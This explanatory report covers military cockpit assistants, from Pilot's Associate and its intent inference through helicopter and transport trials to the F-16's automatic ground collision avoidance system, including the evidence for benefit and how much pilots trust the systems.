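In early studies, contractors settled on five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, often in if-then form. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991), written by the Air Force's chief engineer and manager on the programme, describes two assessors, two planners and an interface. Situation assessment works out what is happening outside the aircraft, and system status works out the condition of the aircraft itself. The tactics planner responds to immediate threats. The mission planner works out how those threats affect the route and timings the pilot was briefed on. The pilot-vehicle interface connects all four to the pilot through displays and speech.

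Lockheed demonstrated the parts working together in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission as the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

Integrating the parts was harder than building them. In *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* (David S., 2013), Lockheed's technical lead recalls that each group of specialists explained its own contribution at the first planning meeting, but nobody answered when someone asked who would integrate the work. The difficulty later reappeared in the software. Each expert system worked toward its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. A tactics planner might recommend full power to escape a missile while a mission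 planner recommended saving fuel. Lockheed's team needed a way to choose between conflicting recommendations, and the obvious one was to find out what the pilot was trying to do.

### Inferring intent from actions

A pilot in combat has no time to answer questions from a computer, so the team used a plan-goal graph to infer the pilot's intentions from his or her actions. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) calls this graph the key to the architecture. It has the pilot's possible actions at the bottom, the plans that could explain each action above them, and the goals those plans serve at the top.

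Rouse and Hammer illustrate the method with the landing gear in their NASA report, *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*. When a pilot raises the gear, the graph contains four possible explanations: the pilot is climbing after take-off, abandoning a landing to go around, preparing to land with the gear up, or cycling the gear because it failed to lock. Each link has a rule that checks the explanation against the state of the aircraft. For instance, a deliberate gear-up landing makes sense only if at most one of the three legs works after several attempts.

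The software then searches upwards from the surviving plan until it reaches a plan or goal that is already active. Other links mark plans that cannot be active together, such as a normal landing and a low-thrust landing. A third kind of link connects each plan to the information it requires, so when the software infers a landing, it can display the airport map and radio frequencies without the pilot asking for them. If no plan explains an action, the software passes the action to a separate error monitor.

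Inferring a pilot's plan is different from recommending one. Rouse and Hammer reject a rule that infers a low-thrust landing whenever system status reports an engine fault, because a pilot may practise such a landing with healthy engines. The software should instead check how much thrust the pilot is using, since an engine fault shows only what the pilot perhaps ought to do, not what the pilot is doing.

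Some actions are ambiguous at first. A pilot who lowers the gear a second time may be making a normal landing or still dealing with a fault, and nobody can tell which until the gear locks or fails to lock a few seconds later. A pilot can also abandon a plan without starting another, which leaves no new action to interpret using the graph.

Rouse and Hammer tested the interface with one retired Air Force pilot who had 5,000 flying hours and knew the system well. The pilot watched a simulated mission in which four advanced fighters escorted eight F-15E strike aircraft to an enemy airbase, and commented on the displays. The live software ran several times slower than real time, so the researchers had to replay recorded messages and the pilot could not fly the aircraft.

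The session turned up 22 problems in 37 minutes. With one pilot, one scenario and no comparison, that count is weak evidence of how often the system would go wrong, but the kinds of problem are informative. Only one involved a badly set number, although the interface held more than 500 information requirements with five to ten settings each. The system did well on what its designers had planned for, but most of the problems involved things they had left out, and combat is likely to include such things. For example, the software could not represent the pilot's need to see where certain friendly aircraft were, which is a serious gap in an escort mission.

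A different approach keeps several explanations open and gives each a probability. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), written for NASA, describes a prototype that tracked the likelihood of competing goals over time, using the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and radar findings. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal).

A goal is more probable if it was likely to begin with and if a pilot pursuing it would probably take the observed actions. A designer can then require, say, 80% confidence before the software rearranges a display. But the probabilities cover only the goals on the list, so a pilot with a different goal will still appear to be pursuing one of those listed.

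*Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) proposes a system for helicopter pilots who work with uncrewed aircraft. Many assistants depend on a plan written before the flight and stop being useful when the situation makes that plan obsolete. The proposed system would instead work out which plans could explain the pilot's actions in the current situation. In *Towards Intelligent Companion Systems in General Aviation*, Jamakatel, Bercher and colleagues (2023) developed a related method for light aircraft and found it fast enough for real-time use. Speed is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 1988, but a faster search does not fix gaps in the model.

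### Permissions and a trial with helicopter crews

The US Army applied the Pilot's Associate design to a two-seat attack and scout helicopter in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes a system that kept a network of every task the crew could perform and tracked which were active, expected or complete. The system also did two things that Pilot's Associate had done less well or not at all.

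One was a small display of what the software had inferred. Four lighted buttons showed the current mission phase and the top task of the pilot, the copilot and the software. Either pilot could press a button to correct a wrong inference, a simple remedy that works only if someone has time to look at the display.

The other was a set of permissions the crew agreed before take-off. For a report on a newly sighted enemy, the crew might allow three arrangements: the copilot writes it, the software writes it and the copilot approves it, or the software writes and sends it alone. These are roughly levels 1, 5 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. During the flight, the software could choose only among the permitted arrangements, weighing the crew's stated preferences against the workload each option would cause. A crew could therefore give the software much more authority over reports than over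 weapons.

Boeing hosted a simulator trial at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Eight pilots in four crews trained for about 25 hours each, then flew with and without the associate. Both conditions had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, so the comparison isolated the effect of the software that tied the equipment together. Each crew flew fourteen short scenarios and four full missions lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, half of them with the associate. The researchers varied which condition came first in the full missions.

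| Measure in the 1998 trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 46 with the associate, 57 without; statistically significant |
| Pilots' ratings of their effectiveness in four mission tasks | More than half a point higher on a five-point scale |
| Own performance on the NASA-TLX | No significant difference |
| Display behaviours that met the preset standard of 3.5 out of 5 | Three of four |
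| Pilots who left every display behaviour switched on in the full missions | All eight |

The evidence that workload fell is good, because the baseline was strong and the crews flew realistic missions. The evidence on performance is weaker. Pilots reported being more effective at particular tasks but did not rate their performance differently on the workload questionnaire, and Miller published before the team had finished analysing the objective performance data.

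The developers lacked the time and money to implement task allocation, the part that matters most for dividing the work, so the trial did not test the permissions. They implemented intent inference for only one task, reacting to an unexpected enemy contact. Pilots said the software frequently recognised this task correctly but sometimes started the response when they meant to carry on past the threat. The 11-point reduction therefore came from choosing displays, removing clutter and offering plans. The trial did not test what happens when software takes a task away from a crew.

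Comparisons of equipment cannot settle that question either. In *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*, Heers and Casper (1998) had four crews fly four scenarios with a baseline package and with an advanced one that had more equipment and longer-range sensors. Crews who see threats sooner may find the work easier whether or not software infers their intentions.

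### Error or change of mind

German researchers concentrated on moments when a pilot does something unexpected. In 1993, Reiner Onken of the armed forces university in Munich set two requirements for CASSY, a cockpit assistant. First, it should direct the crew's attention to the most urgent task. Second, if the crew were still overloaded, it should automatically turn the situation into one they could handle normally, which is in effect adaptive automation.

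CAMA, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, applied the same ideas to military transport flights. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes a loop of monitoring, diagnosis, planning and execution, much like Boyd's. CAMA compared the pilot's behaviour with two models, one based on handbooks and air traffic rules and the other on the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot departed from both, CAMA classified the departure as an error or as intentional. It warned the pilot of an error and proposed a correction, but if the departure was intentional, it revised its own plan to match.

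This saves the pilot from explaining every change, but CAMA can misjudge the pilot's intent in two ways, with different consequences. If the pilot descends on purpose and CAMA treats it as an error, the pilot hears an unnecessary warning. If the pilot descends by accident and CAMA treats it as intentional, the software incorporates the descent into its new plan and gives no warning. CAMA's separate ground warning limits the damage in that case, but no equivalent safeguard exists for a pilot who has misidentified a target.

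Ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in a Munich simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew three missions that combined instrument flight in busy airspace with a low-level run past missile sites to a drop zone, and the researchers added changes of route and destination. On scales from 1 (best) to 7, the pilots gave favourable ratings for flight safety, mission efficiency and the probability of survival. These ratings are opinions, with no comparison against flying without CAMA, and pilots can judge whether advice was clear far better than whether it would prevent a shootdown. Experienced transport pilots then flew with CAMA aboard a research aircraft in March 2000, showing that it could work outside a simulator.

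Onken and Axel Schulte later developed "dual-mode" cognitive automation, which separates two roles that a single system tends to combine. As an assistant, the software works alongside the crew, monitors the whole mission and can point out mistakes. As a subordinate, it carries out delegated tasks, such as flying an uncrewed aircraft that the crew directs through a tablet or helmet display. This distinction helps in setting permissions, because a subordinate needs limits on what it may do, while an assistant mainly needs rules about when to interrupt.

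An Indian proposal would put the same functions into the mission computer, which already controls a fighter's avionics. *Making the Mission Computer Intelligent* (Pitchammal and Sadda, 2013) gives the example of a twin-engined fighter whose oil pump fails over enemy territory. The system status function recommends shutting down the affected engine before its bearings fail. The pilot, anxious to get away, refuses, so the computer proposes running the engine at 80% power and the pilot agrees. The bearings still fail two minutes later, and the mission planner function receives an update that the supersonic route home is no longer possible.

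A missile battery then begins tracking the aircraft. Pilots would normally try to break the radar's lock with a hard turn alone, because a cloud of chaff (radar-reflecting strips) may reveal the aircraft to other batteries. But a fighter on one engine cannot sustain that turn long enough, so the tactics planner combines a turn with chaff. A planner without the engine data would have chosen the wrong manoeuvre, which is a good argument for connecting the parts. However, the comparison with a conventional mission computer was made on paper, without pilots, so it does not test the benefit in practice.

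These designs imply a longer list of components than the original five.

| Component | Its job | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Combines sensor and data-link reports into one picture | One aircraft appears as two |
| Situation assessment | Judges what outside events mean for the mission | An airliner looks like a threat |
| System status | Tracks faults, fuel and remaining performance | Planners rely on an engine that has failed |
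| Mission planner | Revises the route, timing and goals | The plan ignores a recent order |
| Tactics planner | Proposes responses to immediate threats | Escaping one threat exposes the aircraft to another |
| Intent inference | Estimates what the crew are trying to do | Help arrives for the wrong task |
| Workload estimate | Judges how much more the crew can handle | Tasks move at the wrong moment |
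| Task allocation and permissions | Decides who does each task, within limits the crew set | The software acts without authority, or nobody acts |
| Pilot-vehicle interface | Presents proposals and accepts corrections | The crew cannot see what the software is doing |

### Why fighters did not adopt them

None of these systems became standard equipment in a fighter. The first obstacle for Pilot's Associate was speed. The 1988 demonstration took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so advice that should take five seconds would take thirty. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers. The Air Force was pleased with the demonstration and hoped to have a system that could help fly missions within three years. After another demonstration in November 1989, which included reasoning from imperfect sensor data, it moved the project on to preparing the software for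 the pace and uncertainty of battle.

By about 1991, the system clearly would not reach the cockpit. According to Good Science Project, the technology could not recognise certain manoeuvres and accurately predict the resulting geometry, which is basic to air combat. Banks and Lizza listed gaps in reasoning under uncertainty, in modelling pilots and in development tools. They also lacked good techniques for verifying such software.

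Verification may be the hardest of these problems, because testers mostly try situations they have already thought of. Rouse and Hammer considered gaps in such models unavoidable, and repairing one could create another. Their example is adding a separate plan for a quieter climb. The pilot raises the gear the same way in a normal climb, so the software would have two explanations for that action and could not distinguish between them. A fighter's software would need many such additions as weapons, enemy radars and tactics changed.

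Pilots' praise does not replace the missing evidence. David S. recalls that Air Force pilots praised the final demonstration, but he led the work, and a demonstration shows a system in situations its builders chose. The later projects did not supply the evidence for fighters either. The Army's crews flew helicopters under well-rehearsed procedures, CAMA was a prototype for transport aircraft, and the Indian design was a proposal. Cox argued in 2009 that the technology was more relevant than ever, for pilots controlling uncrewed aircraft from thousands of miles away.

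### Adapting to the pilot's workload

Adaptive automation takes on more or less of the work depending on the situation or the operator's workload. The idea appears in the 1984 Air Force plans, in which electronics would handle duties such as fuel management while the pilot dodged a hill or outran a missile. A rule based on events, such as "take over fuel management whenever a missile is in flight", is simple and predictable. A rule based on workload is more flexible but requires an estimate of how busy the pilot is at the time, which the NASA-TLX cannot provide because pilots fill it in afterwards.

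Engineers can estimate a pilot's workload from three main kinds of signal. The first is task load, which software can calculate from the number and difficulty of active tasks. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did this for each possible arrangement of tasks and displays. The method needs no sensors on the pilot, but the estimate will be wrong if the software has inferred the pilot's intent incorrectly, and it doesn't account for the pilot's fatigue or experience.

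Eye tracking shows where a pilot is looking and for how long, and pupil size and blinking can change with mental effort. But bright sunlight also changes pupil size, and a pilot may stare at a display without taking it in. Heart rate tends to rise under strain and its beat-to-beat variation tends to fall, but hard turns, heat and fear affect both. A combination of signals should work better than any one alone, at least where their errors have different causes. *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management*, by US Army and NASA researchers Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues, addresses the problem for the Army's next generation of helicopters.

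The software compares the estimate with a threshold. With a single threshold, it would pass a task back and forth with the pilot whenever the estimate hovered around that value, so designers can use two. On a scale of 0 to 100, the software might take over fuel monitoring when the estimate rises above 80 and offer it back when the estimate falls below 60.

Averaging prevents a brief spike from triggering a change, but it causes delay. If workload jumps from 50 to 90 and the software averages the last 30 seconds, the average after t seconds is 50 + 40t/30. It reaches 80 after 22.5 seconds, by which time a fighter flying at 250 metres a second has covered 5.6 kilometres. Averaging over 10 seconds cuts the delay to 7.5 seconds but allows more false triggers. For a missile already in flight, a rule based on the event itself seems better than either. Measured workload suits pressure that builds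 over minutes better.

Handovers can cause trouble even when the estimate is right. A pilot who misses a handover may do a task the software is already doing, or fail to do a task it has just handed back. A pilot taking a task back also needs to know its current state, which is the problem Bainbridge found in control rooms. But announcing every handover also takes attention. In Rouse and Hammer's test, Pilot's Associate announced which tasks it had taken over even when the pilot could see the effect on the displays, and they counted this as a fault.

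*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Cranfield University in England that examined these details in a simulated Airbus A330 airliner with an overheating engine and an incapacitated second pilot. An assistant worked through the engine checklist and showed a countdown, initially of 5 to 10 seconds, before it acted. The pilot could stop it at any point. Four professional pilots, in two groups, flew six or eight scenarios with different combinations of visual cues, spoken narration and throttles that moved by themselves.

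The pilots disliked the narration, mainly because it could drown out more important sounds and delay urgent tasks. They also thought that turning off an engine's master switch was too significant to leave to the assistant alone. Their comments showed that the authority the assistant was exercising did not match the authority that existing procedures give a pilot. The trial had four participants and was meant to improve the design, so it does not establish how each type of cue affects reliance on the assistant.

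The countdown is worth considering for combat because it needs only a clock, not a workload sensor. However, silence may mean that the pilot agrees, is thinking or has not noticed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, notes that fighters already have a narrower kind of takeover, in which flight-control computers intervene when an aircraft exceeds certain limits. JAPCC favours AI that mostly gives the pilot timely information and perhaps takes control when survival requires it. It asks whether the pilot must authorise even that, but does not answer the question.

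### What language models and learned planners change

Pilot's Associate needed to recognise a vocabulary of roughly 50 words in a noisy cockpit. A language model could accept a request in ordinary speech, such as "get us back to the tanker but stay away from the coast", and convert it into a goal and a limit that a planner can use. Pilots could then much more easily introduce goals that the designers never listed. The pilot would still need to see the goal and the limit on a display before the planner acted on them, because if the system misheard "coast", the planner could produce a sensible route to the wrong place.

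Language models can also explain a proposal, but a fluent explanation may not match the calculation that produced it. It would be safer if the planner supplied the facts, such as fuel remaining and time inside a missile's range, and the language model only phrased them. DARPA has funded an assistant that is closer to use in a cockpit than most. Shephard Media's *DARPA strives for the future helicopter pilot* describes a Northrop Grumman prototype, in an augmented-reality headset for Black Hawk pilots, that is meant to teach new tasks and help pilots recognise errors. These are aims of the contract and not yet evidence of benefit.

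Learned planners address the other main weakness of the 1980s designs, which contained only the tactics that specialists had written down. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions in simulation and favours those that earn rewards, so it can find responses the specialists did not think of. JAPCC warns that incomplete or deliberately corrupted training information can lead to ineffective or dangerous decisions. A learned planner may also produce a manoeuvre without intermediate goals for a plan-goal graph to display. Its designers would need a way to translate the output into a route, a purpose and an expected result before a pilot could judge it.

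The new methods therefore suit some components better than others. A learned planner could fill the tactics role, and a language model could handle much of the interface. Permissions are better left to a short set of fixed rules, separate from both, that engineers can inspect line by line. These rules should block any proposal the crew have not allowed, however good it looks. Command centres face a similar choice with the AI planners in the DASH experiments, though their staff usually have more time to read a plan than a pilot does.

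### Two threats and an overloaded pilot

A hypothetical mission shows how the components would work together. A single-seat fighter is escorting four strike aircraft. Its pilot is flying low through cloud while rearranging a refuelling by radio because the tanker had to leave early. A missile battery's radar begins tracking the fighter from the left. At almost the same moment, a fast contact appears 70 kilometres ahead, heading for the strike aircraft.

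The fighter's warning receiver gives the direction of the missile radar, and a radar aircraft sends the contact's position by data link. Data fusion puts both on one map. Situation assessment labels the contact as probably hostile because it has not answered the coded query. System status shows enough fuel for ten minutes at high speed. The workload estimate is above its upper threshold because the pilot has five active tasks and has missed a radio call.

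The pilot turns right and narrows the radar beam onto the contact. Before these actions, the software had assigned a 50% probability to the goal of evading the missile battery, 40% to defending the strike aircraft and 10% to going home.

| Goal | Starting chance | Chance of the right turn | Chance of narrowing the radar | Product | Updated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade the battery | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0300 | 17% |
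| Defend the strike aircraft | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1440 | 82% |
| Go home | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 1% |

The turn alone barely helped identify the goal, because it suited evasion and defence equally well, but the radar setting distinguished between them. The figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes the two actions are independent once the goal is known, which is only roughly true.

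To serve the likely goal and also deal with the battery, the planners now propose jamming the missile radar, releasing chaff, and flying down a valley whose eastern ridge would hide the fighter on its way to the contact. The interface clears the refuelling page and shows one map with the three proposals.

The software then checks what the pilot has authorised it to do. Before take-off, the pilot allowed it to change displays, monitor fuel and jam any radar that was tracking the aircraft. It may release chaff after a five-second countdown that the pilot can stop. It needs the pilot's approval to change the route, and only the pilot may fire a weapon. The software starts jamming at once, takes over fuel monitoring, which it marks with a small symbol, begins the chaff countdown, and waits for the pilot's answer about the valley route.

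The pilot sees on the map that a second battery farther on has not yet detected the fighter, and stops the countdown. The pilot also rejects the valley, because a controller had closed it to combat aircraft by voice two minutes earlier while a rescue helicopter was working there. Nobody had entered the change into the mission data. The pilot says "stay east of the river", the planner offers another route, and the pilot approves it.

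The contact is flying straight and level with its radar off, and the strike leader mentions hearing earlier about an airliner with a failed radio. Neither fact proves what the contact is, and the software has no rule that connects a remark on the radio with a missing reply to a coded query. The pilot holds fire and asks the battle manager to check the flight plan. The contact turns out to be the airliner.

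When the strike aircraft turn for home, the pilot stays behind to protect the rescue helicopter. This was not part of the mission, so an assistant like CAMA could misclassify it as a navigation error. The pilot presses a button to state the new task, much as the Army's helicopter crews could, and the displays change to suit it. Once the workload estimate falls below the lower threshold, the software offers to return fuel monitoring to the pilot and shows how much fuel is left.

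In this example, the software combined and stored information and did the calculations. The pilot had to supply the changed rule, the doubt about the contact and the new goal during the busiest minutes of the flight. If the pilot had been too busy to respond, the software would have kept jamming and released the chaff, which might have alerted the second battery. It would not have entered the valley or fired at the airliner, because those actions required the pilot's decision.

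## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control for a few seconds and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its purpose is much narrower than that of Pilot's Associate, which was intended to help throughout a mission. US Air Force squadrons have flown with it since late 2014, so the evidence of its benefit includes accident records as well as simulations and test flights.

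The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground without recognising the danger in time. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The pilot may be concentrating on a target, confused about which way is up, or unconscious. Hard turns force blood away from the brain, which can cause G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC).

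Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015), an Air Force dissertation, cites a 2006 Pentagon finding that the rate of these fighter crashes had not changed significantly in 40 years, despite training and warnings. By October 2014, however, the US Navy had credited its own warning system with six saves in the F/A-18, and the Naval Safety Center declared a statistically significant fall in such accidents. Warnings can evidently help pilots who are awake, but a pilot who has passed out cannot respond to them.

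### How the recovery works

The F-16 gets its position and velocity from satellite and inertial navigation and looks up the surrounding ground in a stored digital map. Twelve times a second, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with the terrain plus a safety margin. The designers avoided terrain-mapping radar because its emissions could reveal the fighter to an enemy.

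The pilot flies normally as long as the predicted recovery would clear the ground. When it would not, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. If the aircraft is banked by more than 90 degrees, the autopilot rolls first and starts to pull up as the bank angle drops below 90 degrees. At speeds too low for the wings to produce 5 g, the system can work with as little as 2 g. Two chevrons move in from the sides of the pilot's head-up display and touch to form an X when a recovery is about to start.

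The pilot can override the system, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Allowing this was a difficult choice for the engineers. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes NASA's Mark Skoog as saying that in early tests, when pilots could always override the recovery, even a slight input in the wrong direction could send the aircraft through its minimum height. A conscious pilot is formally on the loop but has very little time to use the veto, and an unconscious pilot is out of the loop.

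In automatic ground collision avoidance, the machine monitors the person, as Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951. The system also fits Bainbridge's advice to use a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds.

### How much height a recovery needs

During the pull, the aircraft follows roughly the arc of a circle. At 5 g the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. One of those five offsets gravity and the other four bend the path upwards. If v is the speed, n the number of g in the pull and g the acceleration due to gravity, the radius of the arc is

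R = v² / (g(n − 1)).

An aircraft diving at an angle γ then loses this much height before it is level:

height lost ≈ R(1 − cos γ).

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 470 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, which has a radius of about 1,590 metres. The formula slightly overstates the loss because gravity acts partly along the flight path in a dive, so less of the lift goes to offsetting it. Allowing for this gives a loss of about 450 metres.

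The aircraft in this example is descending at 177 metres a second, so one second spent rolling before the pull adds 177 metres to the height lost. The strength of the pull also determines how long the software can wait before starting the recovery.

| Pull, from the same dive | Radius | Height lost | Latest start, compared with a 5 g pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 6,370 m | 1,870 m | 7.9 seconds earlier |
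| 4 g | 2,120 m | 620 m | 0.9 seconds earlier |
| 5 g | 1,590 m | 470 m | Same |
| 9 g | 800 m | 230 m | 1.3 seconds later |

The F-16's older warning system relied on pilots to make this 4 g pull. Certified civilian autopilots generally stay below 2 g, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A system limited to 2 g would have to take over almost eight seconds sooner in this dive, when a fighter pilot might still be aiming at a ground target and intending to pull up.

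### Why avoiding collisions is the third rule

The engineers gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. There are good reasons to rank the system's purpose last.

"Do no harm" means that the system should manoeuvre the aircraft only when doing so is very unlikely to make matters worse. If the navigation data degrade beyond set tolerances, the system goes into standby, which leaves the pilot without protection. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of orientation data that the software cannot verify. If the software wrongly calculated which way was up, it might pull the aircraft into the ground.

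"Do not interfere" means that the system should act only after an aware pilot would have done so. To find that point, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew a series of recoveries in 1997. Each pilot pressed a button to start the same automatic roll and pull, rated how anxious the recovery made them, and began the next run lower if still comfortable. For each start, the engineers measured the time available, meaning the seconds left before the recovery would no longer clear the terrain. Pilots tended to find a recovery a nuisance if it started with more than 1.5 seconds available, so the engineers set the software to wait until less than that remained.

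In the 45-degree dive, the aircraft descends 265 metres in 1.5 seconds. A designer concerned only with collisions would keep that margin rather than wait. But pilots can switch the system off, as they have with other systems. Suplisson says that false alarms from an early Navy warning system led pilots to disable it routinely before take-off, and LeClair and colleagues say that civilian operators often ignore or disable such systems. Suppose one system would prevent 98% of crashes but a third of pilots turn it off, while another would prevent 90% and everyone leaves it on. The first would prevent only about 65% of crashes overall, so the second is better.

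Testing before fielding was extensive. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final flight low enough to kick up dust from the desert floor without a nuisance activation. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, counted 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/n rule used earlier for Wood's handlers, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.18% in similar conditions. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included testers of the system on the F-16 and F-35, still expect some nuisance activations in military flying.

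### Pilots and aircraft saved

The newest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a 2 December report on Israel's decision to fit the system to its F-16s. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), a paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the same figures.

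The total may well be out of date. Twelve saves in the nine years to 2023 is about 1.3 a year, and at that rate there would be four more by late 2026. If saves occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in three years is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. Less flying or better training could explain three years without a save, but it seems more likely that people have kept repeating an old number.

For comparison, Suplisson lists 17 F-16s and 14 pilots lost between 2000 and 2013 in accidents that Auto GCAS could have prevented. In these accidents, the aircraft was working, its landing gear was up, and the pilot was disoriented, distracted or incapacitated. At that rate of about 1.2 aircraft and one pilot a year, the Air Force would have expected to lose about 11 aircraft and nine pilots in the nine years after it fielded the system, compared with the 12 aircraft and 13 pilots it counted as saved.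 The similarity makes the official count plausible.

It does not show how many such accidents still happen. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flight into terrain, but a dozen saves are too few to confirm that figure. Even if the system had succeeded in twelve out of twelve real emergencies, its failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

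Forecasts for the F-35 vary too. A 2006 business case predicted that automatic collision avoidance would save 68 aircraft by 2035, whereas the F-35 programme office later estimated that it would prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life. Both forecasts are too uncertain to count as evidence of benefit.

F-16s still crash for reasons that the system does not address. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) describes a September accident in which radio traffic pointed to a possible bird strike. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that the aircraft crashed after partially losing power. An automatic pull-up cannot make up for a failed engine, and an electrical fault may cut off the data that the software needs.

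In 2018, a pilot from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's F-16 display team, died in training as a result of G-LOC, which is closer to the kind of accident Auto GCAS was designed to prevent. Such deaths did not end after the system was fielded, but this one would be a failure of Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had a working system switched on.

### Whether the pilot would have recovered anyway

Calling an event a save assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two cases from 2020 in which this assumption is fairly safe. The pilots lost consciousness at 15,800 and 17,000 feet, and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it. The Air Force Safety Center credits the system with both saves and concluded that the pilots would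 have acted too late without it.

The higher activation, at 4,000 feet (1,220 metres), is consistent with a system that waits until the last moment. In a 60-degree dive at 280 metres a second, for example, the pull-up alone uses about 1,000 metres of that height.

A pilot who loses consciousness will not necessarily crash. The Safety Center reported eight G-LOC events across several aircraft types in the 2020 fiscal year, and nobody was hurt in any of them, though the software activated in only these two. Whether an activation counts as a save therefore depends on timing. The rule against interfering makes this easier to judge, because when the system acts, a pilot who could match its recovery has at most 1.5 seconds left to begin. In the 45-degree example, a pilot who could pull 9 g, about the most an F-16 allows, would have up to 2.8 seconds.

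Fitts and colleagues cited tests in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, even though they were awake and expecting the task. A pilot regaining consciousness would probably take longer and would be unlikely to start with a perfect 9 g pull.

It is less certain that the system saved the aircraft when the pilot was awake but distracted. Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees, quotes one pilot who said an unexpected recovery "prompted me to aggressively recover my aircraft". In that case the software acted partly as an alarm, and the pilot might have looked up a second later without it. This seems a reason to treat a few saves as probable rather than certain, but not to dismiss the total.

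Changes in pilots' behaviour are harder to rule out. If pilots flew closer to the ground because they knew the system was there, it would save more aircraft without reducing crashes by the same amount. The Air Force could test this by comparing ground collisions per flight hour in F-16s with and without the system, for pilots flying similar missions. Older F-16s with analogue flight controls received the system years after the rest of the fleet, which offers a possible comparison, although their missions and pilots may also have differed.

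### What raised and lowered pilots' trust

Many pilots did not want the system at first because they were reluctant to give up control of the aircraft and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals. The first save came weeks after installation and changed many minds. Hobbs and Li cite a study of pilots' trust in which one pilot thought that pilots would probably turn the system off if it made a single mistake. One person's prediction is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Navy's experience of false alarms.

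Experience with the system can also raise trust. Hobbs and Li, summarising related work, report that operators think better of a system as they see it behave as they were told it would. The simple recovery helps because every pilot can learn beforehand what the aircraft will do.

The chevrons on the head-up display could also change how pilots fly. They show that an activation is close, so pilots might begin to use them routinely to judge how low they can safely fly, even though the system is meant as a last resort. Researchers would need flight recordings to find out whether this happens.

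Informal reports suggest that most pilots have come to accept the system. A writer for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, had yet to meet an F-16 pilot who disliked it. But pilots can like the system without having calibrated trust in it, which would include knowing when it is in standby and offers no protection. Edwards AFB reports that pilots in one squadron receive briefings on what the system does and have a checklist item to make sure it is on.

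Auto GCAS also entered service on the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will add it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, even though the Navy's own warning system had already reduced accidents.

### Why the approach may not suit tactical decisions

Auto GCAS solves an unusually clear problem. The ground does not move, almost any pilot would want to avoid hitting it, and engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls. The software can therefore calculate the last moment at which a recovery will work. In a fight between aircraft, the last safe moment to turn away or fire depends partly on what the opponent does next. Good pilots also disagree about when to act, so a tactical assistant designed to wait until an aware pilot would have acted would have no comparable threshold.

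Large military aircraft such as transports and tankers often cannot climb steeply enough to clear a ridge and may need to turn instead, so the software has to choose between escape routes. Suplisson's dissertation proposed a way of calculating the best one and tested it in simulations. The 1.5-second limit would not carry over to other aircraft, because pilots of each type would have to fly tests to establish what counts as a nuisance.

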